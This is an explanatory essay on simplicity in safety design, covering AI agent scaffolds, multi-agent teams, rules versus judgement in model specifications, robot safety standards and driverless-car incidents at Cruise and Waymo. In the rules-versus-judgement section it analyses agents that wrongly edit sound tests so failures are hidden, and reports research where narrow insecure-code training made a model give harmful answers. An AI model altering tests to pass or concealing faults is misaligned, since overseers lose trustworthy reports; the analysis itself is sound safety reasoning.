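A short program can behave in complicated ways even without data. In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, each square on a grid is alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. All other squares are dead at the next step. One starting pattern of five live squares takes 1,103 steps to settle down. Mathematicians have proved that no general method can determine whether a given pattern will eventually die out.

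The number of lines of code is a poor measure of simplicity when a program repeats its steps many times or learns from data. The FAA's definition of a simple device avoids this problem because it depends on whether engineers can establish how the device behaves.

### One network or many modules for driving?

Developers of self-driving cars must choose between modular and end-to-end systems. In a modular system, one component detects objects, another predicts how they will move and a third plans the car's path, with hand-written code connecting them. An end-to-end system uses one network trained to drive directly from sensor data. Tesla adopted this design for city streets with version 12 of Full Self-Driving in early 2024. According to the release notes, the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code.

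The engineers then have much less code to maintain, and they don't have to decide in advance what information each module should pass to the next. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, gave an example in October 2025. A car should wait for chickens that are crossing the road but go around geese that have settled there. A detector that reports only "bird, ten metres ahead" leaves out the information the planner needs to choose between waiting and going around.

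However, engineers can also use the reports that pass between modules to find faults. If a modular car runs a red light, its records can show whether it failed to detect the light or detected it and planned badly. With a single network, engineers may have to work out the cause by experiment. They then correct the fault by retraining the network, which can change how the car behaves in other situations, so they have to test much more than its response to red lights.

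Research does not clearly favour either design. In 2023 Daniel Dauner and colleagues found that a planner made of simple rules outscored learned planners in nuPlan, a driving simulation. But nuPlan gave every planner an accurate list of nearby objects, so the result doesn't show how the planners would compare in cars that have to find those objects themselves. Zhiqi Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that on nuScenes, a popular test of end-to-end driving, a planner using the car's own speed and recent movement could do about as well as one using its cameras. Good scores on that test may therefore reflect shortcut learning.

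Some companies now combine the designs. Waymo said in December 2025 that it trains the parts of its system together, as in an end-to-end network, but also has them output recognisable objects and road features. A separate layer checks the planned path. In January 2026, Nvidia presented a system for a Mercedes-Benz car that runs an end-to-end model beside a conventional one and switches to the conventional one when a safety evaluator assigns low confidence to the end-to-end model. This is close to the Simplex architecture. The company has to maintain both systems, so it loses the saving in code, but the design still has a part engineers can inspect and a simpler system to fall back on.

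Waymo's low rate of injury crashes shows that a system with readable intermediate outputs can drive well. Those outputs may not be the reason, because Waymo's cars also differ from Tesla's in their sensors, their maps and where they drive.

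## Do AI agents work better with fewer parts and simpler rules?

Developers of AI agents, like developers of self-driving cars, can leave most of the work to one model or divide it among many parts. With the strongest models of 2026, a very simple program around the model usually solves about as many tasks as an elaborate one. A single agent often does nearly as well as a team of agents at a fraction of the cost. Extra parts help mainly when they make up for something the model does badly. Developers also have to decide how much to control an agent with fixed rules and how much to rely on its judgement.

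### How an agent fixes a bug

An agent consists of a model, a loop and a scaffold. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a calendar program that leaves out 29 February:

1. The scaffold sends the model its instructions, the user's request and a list of tools.
2. The model replies with a command that searches the program for the leap-year calculation.
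3. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
4. The model replies with a correction, and the scaffold changes the file.
5. The model asks to run the program's tests. One fails, so the model revises its correction and runs them again.
6. All the tests pass, and the model replies with a report instead of another command, which ends the loop.

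Almost all agents follow this pattern, according to the technology site The Decoder. The scaffold resends the conversation at every step because the model retains nothing between steps. On a long task, the conversation can outgrow the context window, which is the most text the model can process at once. The scaffold then has to shorten the conversation or stop.

### Do errors add up over a long task?

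If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

This is the same calculation as for a machine that needs all of its parts to work, and it makes long tasks look very unlikely to succeed. With 1,000 steps, the chance of completing all of them is about one in 23,000.

But the calculation assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. In the calendar example, the first correction was wrong, and the failed test exposed it at the cost of a few extra steps. If the agent notices and repairs a share d of its mistakes, its chance of success over n steps becomes:

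(1 − 0.01 × (1 − d))^n

| Share of mistakes repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes can therefore work ten times as long with the same chance of success. A scaffold can help an agent repair mistakes in simple ways. The one Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* passes error messages back to the model instead of stopping, checks each Python file for obvious errors as soon as the model edits it, and sends a reminder if the model keeps repeating one command.

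Some mistakes, such as a payment to the wrong person, cannot be repaired, and others produce no error message. The steps are also not independent. An agent that misunderstands the request at the first step may write tests that contain the same misunderstanding, and those tests will all pass.

### The early case for simple agents

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, published in December 2024, advised developers to start with the simplest solution and add complexity only when it demonstrably improved results. Anthropic had worked with dozens of teams and found that the most successful used simple patterns instead of elaborate frameworks. Frameworks hid the model's prompts and responses, which made faults harder to find.

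Anthropic's engineers spent more time on their coding agent's tools than on its instructions. After moving to a different folder, the model kept making mistakes with file locations given relative to the current folder. The mistakes stopped when the engineers changed the tool to require full locations. The redesign removed the hazard instead of adding a warning about it, as in Kletz's chemical plants. This is one company's experience rather than an experiment, but benchmark results from the time were consistent with it.

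The main benchmark was SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source programs, with hidden tests to check each fix. *Agentless* (2024) describes a system that always locates the bug, writes possible fixes and then tests them, instead of letting the model choose its next action in a loop. It fixed 96 of the 300 problems in a smaller version of the benchmark, at $0.70 per problem, and beat every open-source agent of the time.

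SWE-bench's creators later asked whether an agent could be "100x simpler" and still work nearly as well. They built mini-swe-agent to find out. The agent itself is about 100 lines of Python, and its only tool is a command line. It solved more than 74% of the 500 human-checked problems in SWE-bench Verified.

These two systems are simple in different ways. Agentless restricts the model to a fixed sequence of steps, while mini-swe-agent has few parts but lets the model do almost anything. The fixed sequence suited weaker models. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, Agentless scored 38.8% and an ordinary agent 23.2%, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). Better models then made mini-swe-agent's less restricted design effective. In the same survey, it scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. By September 2026 it had reached 97% with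 Claude Opus 5, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

### Do elaborate scaffolds help the models of 2026?

A score of 97% shows that a simple scaffold can be good enough for that benchmark, but an elaborate one might still do better. To find out, researchers have to run the same model in both scaffolds.

METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI agents can do, compared scaffolds by the length of the tasks that agents could complete. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in a very simple loop. When METR resampled the results to account for luck, Claude Code did better in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce. GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's general-purpose scaffold.

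Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, made a larger comparison of seven models in three scaffolds: mini-swe-agent and two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode. They also repeated the same combinations to measure how much results vary by chance. On 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 36 or 37 problems in Claude Code, 37 in mini-swe-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

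The scaffolds differed more in cost than in score. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode without solving detectably more tasks. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40-fold. But the simplest scaffold does not always use the fewest tokens. Mini-swe-agent sends the least text with each step, yet with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it used the most tokens of the three, because leaving out tools shifted some of the work to the model, which took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

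Extra parts do help when they address a particular weakness:

- **A small context window.** In *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), shortening old tool results and responding to stalled work raised the number of solved problems from 43 to 72 out of 169. The window held only 20,480 tokens. Fan and colleagues found that managing the conversation helped less as the window grew.
- **A weaker model.** In Fan and colleagues' tests, a written plan helped weaker models solve more tasks, but mostly just saved stronger ones money. Special tools for reading and editing files helped models that were poor at using a command line.
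- **Replies that are too long.** OpenCode did not ask a model to continue when a reply hit the length limit. With Qwen3.8-27B this happened in 34 attempts, and all but one failed.

Developers can therefore remove some parts as models improve. But these benchmarks count solved tasks and do not measure damage done along the way. Fan and colleagues' scaffold also blocks access to files outside the project, prevents the model from overwriting a file it has not read, and checks whether each action is permitted. Removing those safeguards might not change a benchmark score.

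### When does a team beat a single agent?

A developer can also add more agents, each with its own conversation. The agents can work on several parts of a task at once and check each other's work. But they have to explain things to one another, and some information gets lost.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identified 14 kinds of failure in more than 1,600 records of agent teams at work. Some came from vague instructions about the task or each agent's role, and others from weak checking of the final result. Still others arose between agents, such as when one withheld information that another needed. Six popular systems failed on 41% to 87% of their tasks. Those figures come from different benchmarks and don't show how a single agent would have done on the same tasks.

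Researchers at Google and MIT made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They tested single agents and four kinds of team, with the same tools and equal computing budgets, in 260 combinations of model, team and task. On five of the six benchmarks, the average success rates were:

| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% |
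| Web research | 32% | 35% |
| Office work | 63% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% |

On the sixth, command-line tasks, the results were mixed. Averaged over everything, teams made almost no difference.

Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the companies' filings, and a coordinator combines what they find. Crafting is harder to divide because it is a short sequence in which each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting job was necessary, and the messages between them used up the budget for thinking.

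Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. That threshold is only a rough guide because their statistical model explains less than half of the variation in results, the software benchmark used only 20 tasks, and the newest models they tested date from 2025. They also report that errors grew 17-fold in teams whose members worked without communicating, compared with about fourfold in teams with a coordinator. But these figures are estimates of the extra work caused by errors, based on the agents' records. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

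*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from teams of agents. A message that summarises a conversation can lose information about the task but cannot add any. So a single agent that uses its context perfectly should do at least as well as a team given the same amount of thinking. Real agents use long contexts imperfectly, so teams can still do better. In the paper's experiments, single agents matched or beat teams when both had the same adequate budget for thinking.

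Most other comparisons show similar results. *PACE* (2026) pooled 360 comparisons between teams of agents and a single agent sampled several times. The teams scored about five percentage points lower on average and did better in only 24% of cases. Half of a similar set of comparisons in the same review came from one study, so the exact average matters less than the fact that teams tended to score lower. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that teams designed by software did worse than repeated sampling while costing up to ten times as much. However, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports higher scores for teams, with 71.4% for a layered team of models and 70.0% for agents that debated, compared with 68.7% for repeated sampling.

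### What a team adds to a large programming job

Fixing a bug involves little work that agents can split up, so building a whole program is a fairer test of teams. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, gave agents the documentation of existing programs and asked them to write the programs from scratch. In some runs, the main agent could delegate work to up to 20 others. On randomly chosen tasks, delegation raised the pass rate on hidden tests by one to five percentage points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8.

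The gain was larger on some hard tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt a database tool called atlas, a single agent stopped once its own checks had all passed, but its program passed only 47% of the hidden tests. A team's program passed 77%. Lyu and colleagues then gave a single agent a short instruction to try every feature of the original program before writing any code, and to check each one again before finishing. It reached 75%. Most of the team's advantage had come from more checking, which did not require a team. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 88% on its own, and a team added only two points.

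Teams had two other advantages in runs of up to 20 hours, though these runs covered only three tasks. First, a single agent with a very long conversation tended to keep making small edits to the same code, and handing its work to a fresh session sped up early progress. Second, teams split their code into more files and shorter functions. On a task where the single agent put nearly everything in one file, the team finished clearly ahead at equal cost. Where the single agent wrote separate modules, the team was only slightly ahead or did worse.

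### Hundreds of agents at once

Some projects use far larger teams. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the software company Cursor had used hundreds of agents to build a web browser over a week without human guidance. Wilson Lin of Cursor later wrote that the browser proved the concept but "fell far short of polished software".

In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how Cursor then redesigned the swarm. Cursor tested the old and new swarms by having both rebuild SQLite, a widely used database, from its 835-page manual, with the same models and time limit. Using Grok 4.5, the old swarm made 68,000 changes in two hours, but its agents kept overwriting one another. They produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits, including 7,771 in a single file, and Cursor paused the run.

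Both swarms had planning agents that divided up the job and coding agents that did the work. In the new swarm, the planners had to make the design decisions themselves and ensure that no two groups of agents decided the same question. A neutral agent settled conflicting edits, and another agent split any file that grew too large. With the same model, the new swarm had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of a large set of test queries. Every version of the new swarm eventually passed them all.

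The new swarm had more rules and more specialised parts than the old one, but it wrote much simpler code. With one pair of models, both swarms passed every test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines and the new one wrote 9,908. So organising the work in a more complex way can make the product simpler, and the product is what people later have to verify. However, the tests check only the answers to queries, not whether the database survives a power cut.

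Lin's account shows that a well-organised swarm beats a badly organised one, but not that the job needed a swarm, because Cursor graded its single-agent runs only informally. Costs ranged from $1,339 to $10,565, depending on the models. Lin credits much of the quality to reviewing agents with different information and training, which should miss different mistakes. That is a reasonable hope, but Knight and Leveson's students also worked separately and still made many of the same mistakes.

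### Fixed rules or trained judgement?

An agent's instructions can also be simple or complex. Suppose the calendar agent has a rule never to edit a test. The rule is easy to understand, and a program can check whether the agent obeyed it by comparing the test files before and after. But if one of the tests is wrong, for example because it treats 2100 as a leap year, the agent cannot both obey the rule and deliver a correct program that passes all the tests.

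If the test is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 tasks, an agent with a rule against changing tests gets stuck 20 times. An agent that relies on judgement might correct the test in 19 of those tasks. If it also wrongly changes a sound test in 1% of the other 980, it fails about 11 times in total. It fails less often, but about ten of its failures are hidden because the changed tests pass. An agent that gets stuck can at least report the problem to a person.

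Anthropic weighed rules against judgement in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to identify, and make a model harder to manipulate. But it generally prefers judgement, because rules cannot anticipate every situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. Anthropic also worries about what a model learns from a rule that doesn't serve its purpose. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this won't help the person, might learn that protecting itself matters more than the person does.

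The constitution sets fixed rules for a few extreme cases, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties, and no instruction or argument can override them. The rules forbid actions and never require Claude to prevent something, so Claude can always follow all of them at once by refusing. A reactor's shutdown system is simple in the same way, because it has one response to every danger. Anthropic also asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, in case training has left Claude's judgement flawed.

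OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, puts more weight on who has authority. Instructions from OpenAI rank above those from developers, which rank above those from users. Nobody can override the top-level rules, and OpenAI tries to keep these few because they bind everyone who uses its models. If two of these rules conflict, the model should do nothing. Developers or users can change the defaults, which rank below these rules. Models still need judgement, because they should consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording.

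### What experiments show about rules

In 2023, Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic compared models trained on one general principle with models trained on a list of specific ones. The general principle was, roughly, to do what is best for humanity, and the specific ones were to avoid particular traits such as a desire for power. The largest models generalised well from the single principle and stopped expressing such desires, but more detailed principles gave finer control over specific harms. The experiment measured what chatbots wrote, so it did not test the actions that today's agents also take.

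Experimental evidence also supports Anthropic's worry about what models learn from narrow training. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The reason for the behaviour changed what the model learned from it, which supports explaining rules to a model instead of only enforcing them.

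Written rules can also leave much undecided. Jifan Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced models to choose between legitimate values, such as a company's profits and fairness to its customers. Twelve leading models differed significantly on more than 70,000 of them. Frequent violations of the Model Spec by OpenAI's models were 5 to 13 times as common on requests that produced strong disagreement. Three AI models that judged whether answers complied with the Spec agreed only moderately, so compliance was not always easy to check either.

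None of these experiments measured the harm agents did on the same long tasks when they followed fixed rules and when they used their own judgement. Until one does, developers can reduce the risk by enforcing the most important rules in the scaffold, where they don't depend on the model's judgement. But blocking the editing tool from changing tests achieves little if the model can overwrite the same files from a command line. It is safer to keep a separate copy of the original tests, run those at the end, and ask a person to approve any change to them.

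## How simple can a robot's safety design be?

Robot designers can make a machine too weak or too slow to injure anyone, an option that developers of software agents lack. A robot like that needs only a few simple safeguards. Stronger robots rely on sensors, software and a fallback, which is usually to stop. Stopping is about as simple as a fallback can be, but it does not suit every machine or every place, as incidents with driverless cars in San Francisco have shown.

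### Remove the hazard, then guard it, then warn

ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, puts protective measures in a fixed order. The designer first changes the machine itself to remove or reduce a hazard, for example by limiting forces and speeds, as IDEC Factory Solutions' *How to Reduce Risks* explains. If that is not enough, the designer adds guards and protective devices. Warnings and instructions come last, for any remaining risk.

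An older edition, ISO (2003), explains this order. A measure built into the machine will probably keep working, but guards can fail, people can get around them, and users may ignore instructions. Kletz made much the same argument about chemical plants.

Suppose a robot arm lifts metal castings into a press and could crush a worker against the frame. The designer would work through these measures:

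1. **Design.** Move the frame back so that a person fits in the gap, and choose motors no stronger than the castings require.
2. **Guards.** Put a fence around the arm, with a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the gate.
3. **Warnings.** Put a sign on the fence and train workers to free a jammed casting safely.

A wider gap protects a worker even if nobody maintains it. A switch can break, or a worker in a hurry can tape it down. A sign works only on people who read and obey it. But the task limits what design can achieve. If each casting weighs 80 kilograms, a weak robot arm cannot lift it, and the factory needs a fence.

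### Why a weak arm needs less clever software

ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, covers arms that work near people without a fence. ISO (2025) is the latest edition of its first part. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, the second part now includes ISO/TS 15066, an older specification for such arms. That specification describes two main ways to protect people from an arm that moves by itself.

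One is to keep the arm away from them. Sensors measure how far away the nearest person is, and the arm slows or stops if the distance falls below a minimum:

minimum distance = distance the person walks + distance the arm moves before it stops

Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The controls take 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. In that time the person covers 0.64 metres and the arm 0.25, so the minimum safe distance between them is 0.89 metres, plus an allowance for sensor errors. If the arm moves twice as fast with the same brakes, the minimum rises to 1.92 metres, plus the same allowance.

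The other way is to allow contact but limit its force. ISO/TS 15066 set a limit for each part of the body. For the chest, it was 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, if the arm presses a person against something, and 280 newtons for a brief blow. Engineers can estimate the force of a blow as:

force = speed × √(stiffness of the body part × combined mass)

The combined mass is 1 ÷ (1/mass of the body part + 1/moving mass of the arm). With the specification's figures for the chest, 40 kilograms and 25,000 newtons per metre, the limits on speed are:

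| Moving mass of the arm | Combined mass | Highest speed for a blow of 280 newtons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 3.6 kg | 0.93 metres per second |
| 100 kg | 28.6 kg | 0.33 metres per second |

The light arm can therefore move almost three times as fast. Weak motors help even more when the arm presses steadily. If the motors cannot push harder than 100 newtons, no software error can make them exceed the 140-newton limit. An arm that can push with 2,000 newtons needs sensors and software that detect contact and stop it almost at once, and someone has to verify them.

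The 2025 edition reflects this difference by dividing robots into two classes. IDEC, which makes safety controls, explains that the class depends on the robot's mass, maximum force and maximum speed. According to IBF Solutions, the safety controls of the very weak robots in Class I usually have to meet only performance level b. That level allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, while level d, the traditional requirement for industrial robots, allows no more than one per million hours. The standard also specifies how to measure a Class I robot's maximum force, as ANSI, the American standards institute, notes. A manufacturer can therefore use a force gauge to prove that an arm is weak, without analysing its program.

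A weak robot arm can still be dangerous if it holds a knife. IDEC reports that the 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" and refers instead to collaborative applications. This change is sensible because the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings affect safety as much as the arm does.

### Brooks's simple layers

Limiting a robot's force keeps it simple by limiting what it can do. *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), by the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, describes an attempt to build robots that were both capable and simple. Most mobile robots of the time worked in stages. They sensed their surroundings, modeled them, planned a route and then moved. If one stage failed, the whole robot failed.

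Brooks replaced the stages with layers, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer moved the robot away from obstacles. The next made it wander, and the one above that sent it towards distant places. Brooks got the lowest layer working first and left it unchanged while adding the next. He called the design the subsumption architecture because a higher layer took control by briefly replacing signals inside a lower one. If the top layer crashed, the robot could still wander without hitting anything.

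Brooks's layered approach worked well for simple behaviour. His robots moved around a busy laboratory without a detailed map, and in 1989 a six-legged robot called Genghis walked over rough ground. Brooks later co-founded iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaners used similar layered behaviours and sold in the tens of millions.

But Brooks had also planned higher layers that would reason about objects and change the robot's plans, and the robots never reached that stage. A robot that only reacts to its sensors has trouble fetching a cup from a room it cannot see. In 1991 Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone of the US Naval Research Laboratory also reported that higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so engineers could not design them separately. Wassyng and colleagues later described the same problem with software modules. Many later robots kept fast, simple layers for reacting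 to obstacles and added a planner on top.

Simple layers alone do not make a robot safe. In Brooks's design, a higher layer could override the one that avoided obstacles. Runtime assurance instead gives the simple component the final decision.

### When stopping makes a robot fall

A factory arm's last resort is usually to stop. When someone presses the emergency button, the motors lose power and spring-loaded brakes lock the joints. This needs no software or electricity, so it still works when almost everything else has failed.

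A humanoid robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If the stop button cuts their power, the robot falls, possibly onto the person who pressed it. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases about 550 joules, while the 4-kilogram arm in the table above carries less than 2 joules at its highest permitted speed.

A legged robot could sit or kneel before switching off to avoid falling, but that takes time and needs working motors, sensors and balance software, any of which may have failed. Engineers would also have to verify this complex manoeuvre as the fallback. They could instead follow the order in ISO 12100, which puts inherently safe design first, and give the robot a wide, heavy base on wheels if it does not need to climb stairs. Otherwise, they can keep people far enough away that the robot cannot hit them if it falls.

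Existing standards do not fully cover industrial robots that balance actively. The standard for driverless trucks excludes them, and ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, according to the proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, published by the British trade association MTA. The new standard would set separate safety requirements for these robots instead of extending rules written for machines that are stable without power. It would apply to robots with any number of legs or wheels, but only in industrial settings, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home.

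ISO lists ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts send comments. Novanta, which supplies robot parts and takes part in the drafting, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests publication in 2028. The company describes the challenge as designing safety systems for machines that can lose stability.

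### The Cruise car that pulled over

A driverless car may block traffic when it stops, so developers often program it to pull over. The industry calls the result a "minimal risk condition". In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) warns that the term means only that the car has come to a stable stop, and that the risk may not be minimal.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against a signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

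Cruise (2024) released a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, which traced what happened after the impact:

1. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane.
2. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.
3. For a side collision, its programmed response was to pull over to the outermost lane. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop.
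4. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software did not accept the position.
5. The car set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 miles per hour.
6. Her body resisted the movement and made the wheels turn at different speeds. The software treated this as a fault in the car and stopped it.

Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its cameras showed her legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them.

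Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the incident. The system apparently did what its designers specified, so verifying it against that specification would not have prevented the dragging. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

The car could have avoided this without working out where the woman was. Its software already treated anything it hit, other than a vehicle, as a possible person. A simpler rule would have kept it still after any such collision until a human had looked. Koopman recommends a brief wait like this. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, and one of them had seen the woman on the bonnet, but by then the car was already moving. Koopman conjectures, plausibly, that public criticism of stranded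 robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars out of the way quickly.

Koopman also criticises the car's behaviour before the impact. The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be out of its way by the time it reached her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, but that a human driver would probably not have reacted in time.

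Cruise recalled 950 cars. California suspended Cruise's permit three weeks after the crash and accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

### Eight hundred cars asking for help

Waiting for remote staff can itself cause a failure, as it did for Waymo's cars in December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but may first ask a remote worker to confirm it can go. On 20 December, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but they sent so many requests that the staff fell behind, and some cars stopped in the road while they waited for an answer.

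In March 2026, San Francisco supervisors questioned Waymo about the December blackout. The Voice of San Francisco reports that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the affected area and stalled there 1,593 times, and that the company had about 70 remote assistants. Each stall lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

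In January Waymo told regulators that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists at least three cars that got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. People also had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Few of these failures would appear in Waymo's crash statistics.

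A queue like this can build up suddenly. Suppose 70 assistants each handle one request a minute. They can keep up with 60 requests a minute, but if requests rise by half, to 90 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, a car that joins the queue waits nearly three minutes.

Asking for help is a good fallback when cars run into trouble separately, but a blackout is a common-cause failure that affects them all at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and blamed an "operational management failure". Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems began, and asked what would happen in an earthquake. Waymo told the supervisors that it had not paused immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

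Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and found them effective in smaller outages. It has since begun sending the whole fleet information about regional outages, so that cars can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out without requesting a check. It has also trained more hotline staff and changed how it ranks urgent problems. It would not tell the supervisors how many cars each remote worker supports. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes state rules that set standards for remote staff and require driverless cars to leave emergency zones.

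Waymo's main fix removes the queue, but it assumes that the company knows where the power is out and can reach its cars. An earthquake that cuts the power might also damage the mobile network the company needs to reach them. The fix also removes the check by remote staff, so Waymo needs good evidence that its cars can judge junctions alone when the traffic lights are out. The 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence, because remote staff may have approved some of them.

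A rule such as "ask when unsure" is too simple if it doesn't account for how many other cars are requesting help at the same time. Cruise's car should have waited, but Waymo's cars waited too long. Collisions with people are rare, so a company can have someone check every one, whereas dark traffic lights can affect hundreds of cars in the same hour.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another appeared to try to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. Waymo had issued an earlier recall after cars drove past signs for closed ramps,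 according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Waymo emphasised that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Highway 101, and it restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It then announced two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where people direct the traffic. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they cover all 4,488 of its cars. Hale (2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final fix for the closed-lane problem.

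The main fault here was in recognising a closure, not in the fallback, but that fault is worse on a freeway, where stopping is harder. A car that slows by 5 metres per second every second needs about 12 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour and about 84 from 65. If it stops in an open lane, the traffic behind may hit it. In a closed lane, it may block construction vehicles if it stops or hit a worker if it carries on. A car that notices a row of cones late can often just stop on a city street, but on a freeway it has to notice them much earlier.

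ISO 12100 gives first priority to measures like keeping the cars off freeways. This removes the hazard without any new software, but it makes journeys longer.

### Fallbacks used outside their setting

In each of these cases, a fallback that was reasonable in one setting did harm in another:

| Fallback | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | An arm with brakes | A humanoid that has to balance |
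| Pull over after a collision | A minor bump from the side | A person under the car |
| Wait for a remote worker | One car at a broken traffic light | Hundreds of cars in a blackout |
| Stop when something looks wrong | A slow city street | A freeway |

Each fallback is simple because it relies on a condition outside the machine, such as brakes that hold without power, an empty road under the car or a remote worker with time to answer. The designers may never have written that condition down, because it was always true where they first used the fallback. When the company builds a new kind of robot, adds cars or opens a new route, the condition may stop being true even though the software hasn't changed. Ariane 5's engineers made a similar mistake when they reused guidance software from a slower rocket.

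Engineers can test many of these conditions cheaply before they expand. They can cut a humanoid's power beside a crash-test dummy, or check whether a stationary car tries to move with a dummy under it. To prepare for a blackout, a company can send its remote staff 800 simulated requests at once and measure how long the last car waits.

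## Should making the technology work as intended come first?

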